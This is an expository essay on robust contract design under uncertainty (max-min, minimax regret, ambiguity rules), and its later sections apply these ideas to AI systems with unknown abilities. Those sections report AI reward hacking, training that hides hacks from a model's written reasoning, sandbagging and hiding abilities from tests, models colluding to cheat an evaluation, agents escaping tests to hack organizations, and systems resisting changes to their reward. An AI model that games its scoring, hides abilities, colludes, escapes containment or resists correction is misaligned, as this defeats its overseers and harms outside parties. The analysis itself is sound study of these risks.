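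*Robust Procurement* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2025) shows that a continuum of schedules shares the best guarantee in problems like this one. Max-min ranks them equally, although some are clearly worse than others. In *Undominated Mechanisms* (Börgers, Li and Wang, 2024), one set of rules dominates another if it does at least as well in every plausible scenario and strictly better in at least one. Here the floor schedule dominates the other two.

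Carroll's contracting problem has fewer ties, because every optimal single contract is linear if the known actions can yield every possible output. In the running example, a bonus of 20 for an output of at least 100 ties with the 20% share only if the known action always yields 100. Even then, neither contract dominates the other. If the agent can also produce 200 at no cost, the bonus earns the principal 180 and the share earns her 160. If producing 200 costs him 24, he does so only under the share, which then earns her 160, while the bonus earns her 80. To choose between the contracts, she needs some view about which of these agents is more likely.

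### Discarding dominated rules

A principal without a prior can at least avoid dominated contracts. In *Undominated monopoly regulation*, Mishra and Patil (2024) work out what this requires of a regulator who does not know a monopolist's cost per unit. They suggest the approach suits a regulator who expects others to criticise any prior she uses.

They find that an undominated policy never asks the firm to produce more than the efficient quantity. It also has a quantity floor, below which the firm never operates. For example, suppose consumers value q units at 4q − q²/2 and the firm has a fixed cost of 0.5. After the fixed cost, producing half a unit every time creates a value of 1.375, while producing one unit half the time creates 1.5 on average. Average output is the same, so the firm's other costs and its incentive to misreport them are also the same, and the second policy is better whatever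 the firm's cost per unit. The floor is the quantity at which consumers' surplus without regulation equals the fixed cost, which is one unit here.

In the running example, this test rules out very little. Any share between 0 and 100% beats a larger one if the agent has a very productive free action, and beats a smaller one if he has a project he would take only at the larger of the two shares. So no such share dominates another, and the principal needs another rule to choose between them.

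### Breaking ties with the next-worst case

Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, extends worst-case reasoning to ties. The designer does the following:

1. For each set of rules, list her payoffs in all the possible states, from lowest to highest.
2. Keep the rules with the highest lowest payoff.
3. Among those, keep the rules with the highest second-lowest payoff, and continue up the list until no ties remain.

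In his example, a seller faces a buyer who values each unit of quality at either 1 or 2, and producing quality q costs q²/2. The seller's best guaranteed profit is 0.5, which she earns from the low-value buyer by selling him quality 1 at a price of 1. Under max-min, she can sell the high-value buyer any quality from 1 to 3. Quality 2 earns her a profit of 1 from that buyer, while quality 1 or 3 earns at most 0.5, so the lexicographic rule selects quality 2.

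Kambhampati also gives the rule a Bayesian interpretation. The designer has an ordered list of beliefs, each infinitely less likely than the one before, with worse states earlier in the list. She acts as if she were almost certain of the worst case and, if that turned out to be wrong, almost certain of the next-worst.

This gives tiny improvements in bad states priority over large ones in better states. Pavan presents a procurement version in which the rule selects the efficient quantity for every seller. Suppose the buyer's list of possible costs is 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2. If the seller's cost is 1.9, the buyer earns 2.005 under the efficient schedule and 2 under the floor schedule. If it is 1, she earns 2.05 under the efficient schedule and 2.3 under the floor schedule. The rule selects the efficient schedule because it earns her 0.005 more at 1.9, the second-worst cost. If every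 cost between 1 and 2 is possible, this advantage disappears and the efficient schedule is dominated. Mishra and Patil prove that it is also dominated in their regulation problem.

The rule can also waste a lot of surplus. Kambhampati considers a firm that may build something everyone can use, but cannot charge anyone more than they value it. Suppose building costs 5, and each of ten residents values the result at either 1 or 0. Building is worthwhile if at least six residents want it. By his formula, the probability that the firm builds is only 2% if six want it and 22% if eight do. If the cost per resident stays the same and the population grows, the probability falls towards zero unless nearly everyone wants it.

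### Breaking ties with a prior

In Mishra and colleagues' approach, the designer uses her own prior. She shortlists the schedules with the best guarantee, then picks the one with the highest expected payoff under a conjectured model. She can use data to form her beliefs, whereas Kambhampati's designer derives her later beliefs from how badly each state would hurt her.

Suppose the buyer thinks every cost between 1 and 2 is equally likely. If she weren't limited to the shortlist, she would buy 5 − 2c units and earn 2.17 on average, but she would buy only one unit from a seller with a cost of 2 and earn 1.5. The best schedule on the shortlist is the floor schedule, with which she earns at least 2, and 2.08 on average.

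This is their general result when the designer is unsure only about costs and her conjecture meets standard regularity conditions. She follows the Bayesian schedule, but never buys less from any seller than the quantity that is efficient for the highest-cost seller. A Bayesian designer buys little from high-cost sellers so that she can pay low-cost sellers less. If high-cost sellers are more common than she thought, she loses more by buying too little from them than she saves on the others, and the minimum quantity limits this loss.

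The floor may not be enough if the buyer might also overestimate the good's value. Suppose she conjectures a value of 5q − q²/2, but it might be 4q − q²/2. The Bayesian schedule now buys 4 units for 7 from a seller with a cost of 1. If the lower value is correct, those units are worth 8 and she earns only 1. When the floor schedule fails in this way, the best schedule on the shortlist buys less from sellers with intermediate costs, which also reduces what she must pay sellers with lower costs.

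A designer can use the prior to choose between options with the same max-min guarantee. Mishra and colleagues show that a regulator gets the same best guarantee from controlling a monopolist's price as from controlling its quantity. Under the conjectured model, controlling quantity is better if the regulator wants large markups relative to the uncertainty about demand, while controlling price is better if demand is very uncertain, because sales can then adjust to demand.

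### Accepting 90% of the best guarantee

If only one contract has the best guarantee, the prior doesn't affect the choice. A principal who insists on a guarantee of 64 must offer 20%, however confident she is that the agent has no other actions. Mishra and colleagues therefore also consider a longer shortlist of all contracts whose guarantee is at least a fraction γ of the best one.

Suppose the principal sets γ at 0.9, so that a contract must guarantee at least 57.6. A share α guarantees 104 − 100α − 4/α, so she needs:

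104 − 100α − 4/α ≥ 57.6

Multiplying by α and rearranging gives:

100α² − 46.4α + 4 ≤ 0

This holds for shares from about 11.4% to 35.0%. If she conjectures that the agent has no other actions, she offers the smallest of these shares. She then earns about 88.6 if she is right, compared with 80 from a 20% share.

No other contract on the shortlist does better under this conjecture. Suppose a contract pays the agent B on average for the known action, leaving him B − 4. The agent might also have a free action that copies the known action's output with a probability just above (B − 4)/B and yields nothing otherwise. He would prefer this action, and the principal would earn at most slightly more than (100 − B)(B − 4)/B, which is what a linear contract with the same average pay guarantees. Any contract that pays less than about 11.4 on average therefore guarantees less than 57.6.

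| Fraction γ | Required guarantee | Smallest share | Payoff if the agent has no other actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64 | 20% | 80 |
| 0.95 | 60.8 | 13.4% | 86.6 |
| 0.9 | 57.6 | 11.4% | 88.6 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 8.4% | 91.6 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 6.1% | 93.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 4% | 96 |

The first reduction in the guarantee gains her the most per unit given up. Lowering the guarantee by 3.2 raises her payoff under the conjecture by 6.6, because the guarantee changes slowly near its peak. Lowering it by another 3.2 gains her only 2, and giving up the remaining 57.6 gains her 7.4. Similarly, in the procurement example with γ at 0.9, the quantity floor falls from 2 to 1.37, and the buyer's average payoff rises from 2.08 to 2.16, almost the full Bayesian payoff.

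The principal can still miss opportunities when she chooses from the shortlist. If she offers the agent 11.4% and he could have produced 200 at cost 24, she earns 88.6 instead of the 160 a 20% share would have earned her. If she had thought this project likely, she would have chosen 20% from the same shortlist.

If she requires a fraction of the best guarantee, her choice also depends on options she rejects, as it does under minimax regret. Suppose she can offer only 10% or 12%, which guarantee 54 and 58.7. With γ at 0.9, both are on the shortlist, and she offers 10%. If she can also offer 20%, the required guarantee rises to 57.6, which excludes 10%, so she offers 12%. She can avoid this by requiring a fixed amount instead of a fraction.

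### Rules with a degree of caution

Other rules express the compromise in a single formula instead of using a cutoff. In the table, E(p) is a contract's average payoff under a prior p over technologies. R(p, q) is relative entropy, a measure of how far p is from another prior q. It equals the sum over technologies A of p(A) × ln(p(A)/q(A)).

| Rule | Value of a contract | What the parameter measures |
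| --- | --- | --- |
| Hurwicz | h × lowest payoff + (1 − h) × highest payoff | h: pessimism, from 0 to 1 |
| Contaminated prior | (1 − ε) × E(p) + ε × lowest payoff | ε: doubt about the prior p |
| Smooth ambiguity | the average of φ(E(p)) over several priors p, weighted by their plausibility | curvature of φ: dislike of ambiguity |
| Variational | the minimum over p of E(p) + C(p) | C(p): how implausible p is |
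| Multiplier | the minimum over p of E(p) + θ × R(p, p*) | θ: confidence in a reference prior p* |
| Misspecification | the minimum over p of E(p) + θ × the smallest R(p, q) for any q in a set Q | θ: confidence that some prior in Q is right |

**Hurwicz's rule**, which Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, considers only the worst and best cases. Suppose no action can yield more than 200, so the principal's best case is an agent who produces 200 for free. If h is the weight on the worst case, the best share to offer is 0.2 × √(h/(2 − h)), provided this is at least 4%. The share is 20% if h is 1 and about 11.5% if h is 0.5. Optimism lowers the share because the best possible agent needs no incentive. Minimax regret raises it in this example because it also considers projects that the agent would reject at a low share.

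**A contaminated prior** is easier to interpret. The principal trusts her prior with weight 1 − ε and assumes the worst with weight ε. This is the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule for the set of priors that mix p with any other distribution in those proportions. If p is certain that the agent has no other actions, a share of at least 4% is worth:

(1 − ε) × 100(1 − α) + ε × (104 − 100α − 4/α)

The best share is 0.2 × √ε or 4%, whichever is larger. A principal with 10% doubt offers 6.3%, and one with 25% doubt offers 10%. With about 33% doubt, she offers 11.4%, the same share as when she requires 90% of the best guarantee. Under this conjecture, setting γ at 0.9 is therefore equivalent to giving the worst case a weight of about one third.

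**The smooth rule**, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, suits a principal with several competing theories. Suppose the agent may have a free shortcut that yields 10. The probability of this is 1% under one theory and 10% under another, and she finds the two theories equally plausible. Giving the agent a 4% share earns her an average of 95.1 under the first theory and 87.4 under the second, while giving a 10% share earns her 90 under both.

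A Bayesian averages the two theories and offers 4%, which earns 91.2 in expectation. Max-min over the two theories selects 10%. With the smooth rule, the choice depends on φ. If φ(x) = −e^(−kx), the principal switches from 4% to 10% once k exceeds about 0.18. At that level, she values an even chance of 95.1 or 87.4 the same as a certain 90.

**Variational preferences** come from a 2006 paper by Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini. They let the principal consider many priors while treating some as more credible than others. Ball and Kattwinkel point out that max-min over a set of priors cannot express such differences. Max-min is the special case in which the penalty C(p) is zero for priors inside the set and infinite for those outside it.

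**Multiplier preferences**, which Hansen and Sargent use in robust control, set C(p) according to p's distance from one reference prior. If the reference prior gives the shortcut a probability of 2%, a Bayesian would offer 4%, since 2% is below the 6.9% cutoff. A principal with multiplier preferences offers 10% if θ is below about 38.5. As θ grows, her choice approaches the Bayesian one.

But relative entropy is infinite for any prior that gives positive probability to a technology the reference prior rules out. If p* gives the shortcut a probability of zero, the principal never guards against it, however small θ is. Multiplier preferences therefore protect her against misjudging how common an action is but not against leaving it off her list, whereas a contaminated prior protects her against both.

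***Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*** (2025), by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci, replaces the single reference prior with a set Q. The principal may be unsure which prior in Q is right and also suspect that none of them is. Suppose the priors in Q put the probability of the shortcut between 1% and 5%. Under max-min over Q, she offers a 4% share, as calculated earlier. If she also suspects that all these priors are wrong, she offers 10% when θ is below about 130. Mishra and colleagues contrast this approach with their own, in which a model counts fully towards the guarantee however far it is from the conjecture.

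### Protection against small errors

A principal may trust her list of the agent's possible actions and worry only that her probabilities are slightly wrong. Carroll and Delong Meng (2016) study this case in *Locally Robust Contracts for Moral Hazard*. The principal starts with any contract and then gives the agent a small fraction of her profit. Bernasconi and colleagues later used the same method for unknown costs.

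For example, the marketing director's bonus of 3 earns her only 2.5 (as calculated earlier) if a careful video succeeds with probability 4/5 instead of 5/6, because the influencer then makes a quick clip. Suppose she also refunds a ninth of what she keeps. The refund is worth 0.1 more to him if he makes the video, which exactly cancels the clip's advantage. He makes the video and she earns 3.02. If her original estimate was right, the refund lowers her payoff from 3.5 to 3.11.

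If her model is wrong by at most ε, the best refund size limits her total loss to the order of √ε, the same rate as for mistakes about costs. Carroll and Meng prove that, for small errors, no other modification does essentially better in the worst case unless she tailors it to the details of the problem.

The result assumes that the agent's real actions are close to the ones in the principal's model, so it does not cover a shortcut unlike any action she listed.

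### Who decides how cautious to be

In Mishra and colleagues' main interpretation, a contract designer with a model needs approval from a regulator, a supervisor or senior management. The approver wants the same outcome as the designer but does not trust the model, and so sets a guarantee that the contract must meet. Mishra and colleagues give the example of oil and gas contracts, which must remain viable under conservative price assumptions. Pavan lists limited expertise, legal requirements and value-at-risk obligations among the reasons an approver might ask for a guarantee.

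This division of labor lets the approver in the running example check a guarantee using only the known action's output and cost, without judging the designer's views about unknown actions. But she must still trust the description of the known action and the limits on what other actions are possible. Ball and Kattwinkel's examples show that some guarantees collapse just outside those limits.

The approver also needs a reason for the guarantee she requires. For example, a firm that must earn at least 50 per agent to cover its overheads could require a guarantee of 50. The designer could then offer a share of about 8.9%, which earns 91.1 if the agent has no other actions. This reasoning works best for a firm with many agents whose results are independent, because the guarantee is an average and one agent's output may still be zero.

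The same person can also play both roles, as in Mishra and colleagues' second interpretation, where a designer doubts her own model. She could base ε on how often her earlier models missed something important. If 10 of her last 100 agents used a method she had not listed, an ε of 10% would be a reasonable start, although the rule would treat every surprise as the worst possible one. Her records may also understate how often agents have unlisted methods if her past contracts gave them no reason to use those methods.

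To choose θ, she can use Hansen and Sargent's statistical tests to see which alternatives her data would have revealed. The curvature of φ is a matter of taste, and she can set it by asking how much expected profit she would give up to avoid depending on one theory. Hurwicz's h is the hardest of the three to defend with evidence. Even if she learned that very productive agents are common and shortcuts are rare, she could not work out from the formula how much to lower h.

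## Whether worst-case design suits AI systems with unknown abilities

People who build or use an AI system rarely know everything it can do, much like Carroll's principal, who knows some of the agent's actions and suspects there are others. But nobody picks a system's abilities to harm its user, so it isn't obvious that the user should choose a contract by assuming the worst about them.

### Paying with money and paying with reward

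The contracting model can describe a business that pays a company to run an AI system. It can also describe a developer who trains a system with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does.

| In the model | A business pays a provider | A developer trains a system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | The provider | The system |
| Pay | Money | Reward |
| Output | A result the business can measure, such as sales | A result the developer can measure, such as software tests passed |
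| Cost | Computing and staff time | Penalties for time or length, and anything else that counts against an action |
| Unlisted action | Running a cheaper model than the client expects | Scoring well without doing the task |

The contracting model fits well when a business buys from an AI provider. Dütting and colleagues note that providers usually charge by subscription or by the amount of text. Suppose the business instead offers the provider a 20% share of output, knowing that the provider can produce 100 by spending 4 on computing. This share guarantees the business 64. In the worst case, which is fairly realistic, the provider uses a small AI model that produces 80 at almost no cost.

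Training is different because the reward doesn't come out of the developer's output. Suppose she gives the system r points for each unit of output, and the known action costs it 4 points. It will take an unlisted action only if that action yields at least 100 − 4/r. Output therefore can't fall below 80 if r is 0.2, 96 if r is 1, or 99.6 if r is 10. The trade-off that led to the 20% share no longer exists, so she should reward output heavily.

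A designer can only reward what she can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, one that leaves some situations out. Designers can't think of every situation, some take too much effort to specify, and some goals can't be turned into a reward with known methods. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models, since a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible response to every possible input.

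Suppose the score can overstate an action's true value by up to 30. With 10 points per unit of measured output, the developer's guarantee falls from 99.6 to 69.6. If a worthless result can earn a full score, she has no useful guarantee. If an unlisted action can also damage something outside the task, her worst case is a loss. A larger reward doesn't help, because the system earns it for the measured result whether or not that result is real.

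A developer can try to measure more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare giving an AI system the true human utility function to selling the project to the agent. They suggest moving partway towards this, for example by making a photo-tagging system's reward depend on advertising revenue and bad publicity as well as on its tags. But they also draw on economists' work on agents with several tasks to argue that a developer may need to weaken some rewards. If she can measure a self-driving car's speed well but its courtesy to other drivers badly, she may need to reward speed less so that the car doesn't sacrifice courtesy.

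Human agents also face constraints that the contract doesn't mention. A person hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, he expects to pay for the damage, lose his job or feel ashamed if he breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase. An employer can often leave vandalism and theft out of her model because courts and reputations deter them, but an AI developer has to consider such actions.

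This makes Carroll's warning about agents who might steal all the output more important. Training may also give a system tendencies that have the same effect as an agent's enjoyment of an unlisted action. In the running example, a possible benefit of 32 raises the max-min share to 60% and lowers the guarantee to 16. A developer can outweigh a benefit of known size with more reward, but no reward is large enough if the system can alter its own score.

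### Abilities that nobody chose

Much of the disagreement about worst-case design comes from the word "adversarial", which people use even when the only problem is that they don't know what a system can do. A finished system's abilities depend on how its developers built it and which tools its user connects to it. They don't change when the principal picks a contract, so she can draw the contract at random to raise her guarantee. Considering the worst case over technologies is then only a way to handle her ignorance. A prior makes better use of any evidence she has about how common an ability is. Without such evidence, minimax regret at least accounts for the opportunities she might miss, provided she can bound what the system might achieve.

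AI systems differ from human agents in a way that affects this choice. A hundred copies of one model all have the same technology, while a hundred people may each have a different one. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of having a free shortcut that yields 10, and the firm pays a 4% share. The firm expects to earn about 9,170 in both cases. With a hundred unrelated people, about five will have the shortcut and the total will be close to that figure. With copies, either all have the shortcut or none do, so the firm earns 9,600 with probability 95% and 960 with probability 5%.

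A firm that couldn't survive on 960 has good reason to be cautious even if it is certain that the probability is 5%. But this is ordinary risk aversion, which a Bayesian can include in her utility function, so it doesn't require max-min.

### An agent that takes the best-paid action

The boat in the racing game took the action that earned it the most reward, as agents do in every model considered here. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if its reward differs from what people want and it acts on that reward. Max-min, minimax regret and the Bayesian criterion all already include the agent's best response, so this behavior isn't a reason to choose one over the others.

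Harm isn't necessarily unlikely just because few of an agent's possible actions are harmful. If a technology contains a thousand actions and the only harmful one has the highest reward, the agent takes it every time, not one time in a thousand. Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because few of an AI's possible actions would be devastating. He is writing about a system that works against its overseers, but his objection also applies to an indifferent system whose reward is wrong.

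### Training that finds what the reward overpays

Training runs a system through a task many times and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose one behavior in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scoring. Trying a hundred behaviors at random gives about a 10% chance of finding an exploit, and trying five thousand gives a 99% chance. A developer's prior should therefore describe the trained system, in which exploits may be much more common than among behaviors in general.

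Selecting for reward is still different from selecting for harm. Suppose the reward is 20% of correctly measured output, and the system could learn a free action that yields 81 or another that yields 150. In Carroll's model, the worst case is that only the first is available. Training favors the second because it earns 30 points instead of 16.2, and the developer benefits too. She should worry about behaviors that score far above their value. She therefore needs a prior over errors in her measurements, and the more she trains, the more weight she should give to the largest errors. With very strong selection, this comes close to a worst case over measurement errors, but not over everything the system might be able to do.

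Recent experiments support this view of training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built tasks in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding, where a model could score highly by doing something unintended. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest rates and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, raised the rate substantially, while a larger reasoning budget had only a weak effect.

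Training can also remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), the safety report on the model of that name. Google analyzed a small training run in which the scoring put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Features of its solutions associated with reward hacking (exploiting the scoring) became 26% more common, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

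If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, there were about four times as many silent hacks at the end as at the start. A developer who judged by the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. This was a single small run, but Google could compare it with a similar one in which the scoring no longer took the reasoning into account. In that run, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout.

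Shlegeris says he had mistakenly thought of training as an opponent. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, is not directed at producing a harmful model, so it matters how common harmful models are. Suppose 10% of the models that training might produce are harmful, and a test rejects 90% of the harmful models and none of the others. Only about 1.1% of the models that pass are harmful. But if a system is already looking for a way to do harm and has ten available, blocking nine achieves little, because the system can use the tenth.

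### Systems that hide what they can do

A system might also perform badly on purpose when someone tests it. Deng and Li's agents, who reveal only the actions that suit them, already have this incentive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that a more advanced system might withhold information if it predicted that people would use that information to rewrite its reward.

Suppose the principal thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has the shortcut that yields 10. A test finds the shortcut nine times in ten if the system doesn't hide it. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the system has the shortcut falls to 2.4%, which is below the 6.9% cutoff, so she can safely offer 4%. But if half the systems with the shortcut would hide it, the probability falls only to 12.1%, and repeating the test can never bring it below 11.1%. Since this is above the cutoff, she should offer 10%.

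The case for max-min over technologies is strongest when the agent may be hiding abilities. The agent's choices affect its test results, and successful hiding leaves no record from which the principal could estimate how often it happens. She should therefore take the worst case over the technologies that could have produced the results she saw. A Bayesian can include hiding in her prior, as in the example, but has little evidence for the figure of one half used there. Minimax regret is hard to use because hidden abilities make the upper bound on output uncertain.

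Google assesses whether its model recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms on them. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) includes tests of "research sandbagging", or secretly doing poor work on research tasks. These tests help support Anthropic's claim that its models were weak at deception on complex tasks, though the company says it lacks high confidence in its elicitation, meaning its attempts to draw out the models' full abilities.

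Recognizing a test doesn't always improve a system's behavior. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* reports that Gemini 3 broke a rule in 80% of runs, a pattern that included hiding the violation from the user. In some runs it noted that it might be in a test and broke the rule anyway. The principal can therefore still learn from bad behavior in a test, but can learn much less from good behavior if the system might have recognized the test.

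### Planning for the worst without an opponent

Even if nothing is working against the principal, she may have reason to plan for the worst, for instance because she can't undo some kinds of harm. A system that misbehaves once in a thousand runs may look safe in a hundred tests, but ten thousand runs will almost certainly include at least one failure. She can account for small failures by subtracting their average loss, but if a single failure could destroy the business, whether one ever happens matters much more than the average.

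Many small risks can also add up. Shlegeris thinks it unlikely that a terrorist would join the people labeling an AI system's training data in order to poison it, but he can imagine a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. If each has a 1% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 63%. He also cites Ryan Greenblatt's point that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans. Both are good reasons to use more pessimistic probabilities, which a Bayesian can do.

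Researchers may have a different reason to study bad cases. Suppose the chance of avoiding a catastrophe follows an S-shaped curve as safety research advances. A little progress then raises that chance most when it is near 50%, about 25 times as much as when it is 1% or 99%. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore work on worse cases than she expects. Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris quotes, separates such reasons to work on bad cases from reasons to believe that things will go badly. A principal choosing a contract needs reasons to believe that things will go badly.

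Worst cases can also be easier to analyze. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but a method that works under that assumption also works when the eavesdropper reads fewer messages. Similarly, Carroll's principal can calculate her guarantee from the known action alone.

Commenters on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* disagreed about how far this argument extends to machine learning. One thought that proofs about the worst case are often much simpler than proofs about the average. Another replied that learning problems are usually impossible under worst-case assumptions, because no method can predict well in every possible world. A third suggested that low worst-case regret is a more sensible goal than good predictions. Commenters also distinguished between finding the best worst case and finding an acceptable one. The best may be easy to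 find but still have terrible results, while anything acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average.

### What caution gives up

Max-min can rule out a useful system. Suppose a system earns 80 at full scale if it has no harmful ability and loses 1,000 if it has one. A principal who follows max-min won't use it, however small the chance of harm. A Bayesian uses it at full scale if she puts that chance below 7.4%, and otherwise not at all.

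If both the gain and the loss grow in proportion to scale, minimax regret recommends limited use. At a fraction k of full scale, the principal misses a gain of 80 × (1 − k) if the system is harmless and loses 1,000 × k if it is harmful. Her largest possible regret is lowest when these amounts are equal, which happens when k is about 7.4% and gives a regret of about 74. The same reasoning supports the spending limit that Hu and colleagues recommend to headquarters. The case for limited use fails if one copy of the system can do as much damage as a thousand, because limiting scale then doesn't reduce the loss.

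Limited use also lets the principal learn what the agent can do. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks for copies of one model, each action always yields its average output, and the only uncertainty is whether the model has the shortcut that yields 10. The firm can change the share after seeing the result of the first task.

| Plan | Total without the shortcut | Total with the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
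| 4% throughout | 9,600 | 960 |
| 10% throughout | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 4%, then 10% if the first output is 10 | 9,600 | 8,920 |

Max-min selects 10% throughout because its worst total is 80 higher than that of the plan that starts at 4% and allows a revision. But the plan that starts at 4% earns 600 more if there is no shortcut, so its average total is higher unless the shortcut's probability is above 88%. Without the chance to revise, that cutoff would be 6.9%. Minimax regret also selects the plan that allows a revision.

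The result changes if the first mistake is expensive. If taking the shortcut once also causes a loss of 10,000, the firm should start at 4% only if the shortcut's probability is below 5.6%. The plan also relies on the system taking the shortcut on the first task, so it would fail if the system behaved well until more was at stake.

Paul Christiano makes the general argument in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people can collect data and retrain a system before its mistakes add up. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change total utility, k the delay before retraining, measured in decisions, and T the number of decisions. His goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, within a constant times:

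ρk√T

Suppose k is 100 and T is a million. If a single decision can lose at most 1, this expression is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. If a single decision can lose 1,000, it is 100 per decision, which may be more than most decisions are worth. The bound per decision shrinks as T grows, so average performance is enough when the stakes are low and the system runs long enough.

Christiano doesn't prove his bound for modern AI systems, because the standard proof requires a bowl-shaped loss function, which neural networks don't have. He expects a similar bound to hold in practice. His argument also assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones, and he warns that if they can't understand what a system is doing, things could get worse in many small steps. The argument also depends on the system being unable to corrupt its own training or take control before people retrain it. Hadfield-Menell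 and Hadfield similarly caution that an advanced system might resist changes to its reward unless the original reward gave it a reason to accept them.

The principal can use different standards for different kinds of failure. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's idea that people can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. This is close to requiring a guarantee before consulting a prior, except that the guarantee is of acceptable behavior instead of expected profit. This division seems sensible if the principal can say in advance which behavior is unacceptable.

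### What tests can tell the principal

To use any of these rules, the principal needs to know some of what the system can do. Passing a test is good evidence that an action belongs on the list of known actions, because a system may hide an ability but can't complete a task beyond it without cheating. According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), a group of OpenAI's models colluded to cheat on a test of their cybersecurity abilities. They exchanged notes on a secret message board, and staff didn't notice for weeks. A high score on such a test isn't good evidence of an ability until someone checks how the models got it.

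Scores also depend on the prompt. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports an experiment by Google DeepMind. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 67.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but only 36.0% when the researchers added plausible but wrong advice. Warning the model about bad suggestions recovered only part of the difference.

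Suppose a completed task is worth 100 to the principal and an attempt costs the provider 4. If she relies on the higher pass rate, she offers a share of about 24% and expects a guarantee of 38.6. If her staff give bad advice as often as the researchers did, the same share guarantees only 14.8. The best share for the lower pass rate would guarantee only 16, so describing the known action correctly matters much more here than adjusting the share.

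The experiment also weakens the assumption that an agent always takes his best action. The model could complete many of these tasks but didn't when someone suggested a worse method. For a system like this, the principal needs to predict what it will do as well as list what it could do.

Tests can supply upper bounds too, but less reliably. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* treats failure on tests of certain prerequisite abilities as evidence that a model very likely can't scheme successfully. Such a bound holds only if the testers brought out the model's best performance and thought of the relevant test. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling its written reasoning. The test that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model.

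It may be easier to put a lower bound on costs. A provider can't run a large model without computing power, and even a modest bound raises the principal's guarantee. Carroll also considers a principal who observes other variables that affect the minimum cost, which for an AI provider might include computing time. An optimal contract can then pay a constant rate for each of these variables as well as for output, possibly with a fixed payment.

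To form a prior, the principal needs to know how often systems take unlisted actions. In July 2026, Anthropic said its models had left a test and hacked three organizations (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*). OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents, and *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) names Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as one of the victims. In August, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) described an agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website.

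These incidents show that some systems can leave a test and break into other computers, so a principal should include this among the agent's possible actions. She can't estimate how often it happens, because the reports give the number of incidents but not the number of test runs.

In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, AI agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Cross (2026) in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the agents used models from those two companies. The rate is about 8%, with a standard 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent.

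The 8% measures how often a behavior occurs, whereas the probabilities in the shortcut example are for whether an agent has an ability. In the model, an agent who can take a better-paid action always does. But an AI system may take it in one run and not in the next, so the principal also needs to estimate how likely the system is to use an ability it has.

That probability varies widely between settings. The Institute's agents took unauthorized action in 8% of runs, while the models in *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* broke a rule in 65% to 100%. These were different models in different situations, so averaging the rates would mean little. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that more reinforcement learning makes exploitation more common, so records from older models may also be misleading if newer ones have had more of it. A principal with a new system can start from evidence from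 the setting most like her own, and use a range of priors if several seem equally close.
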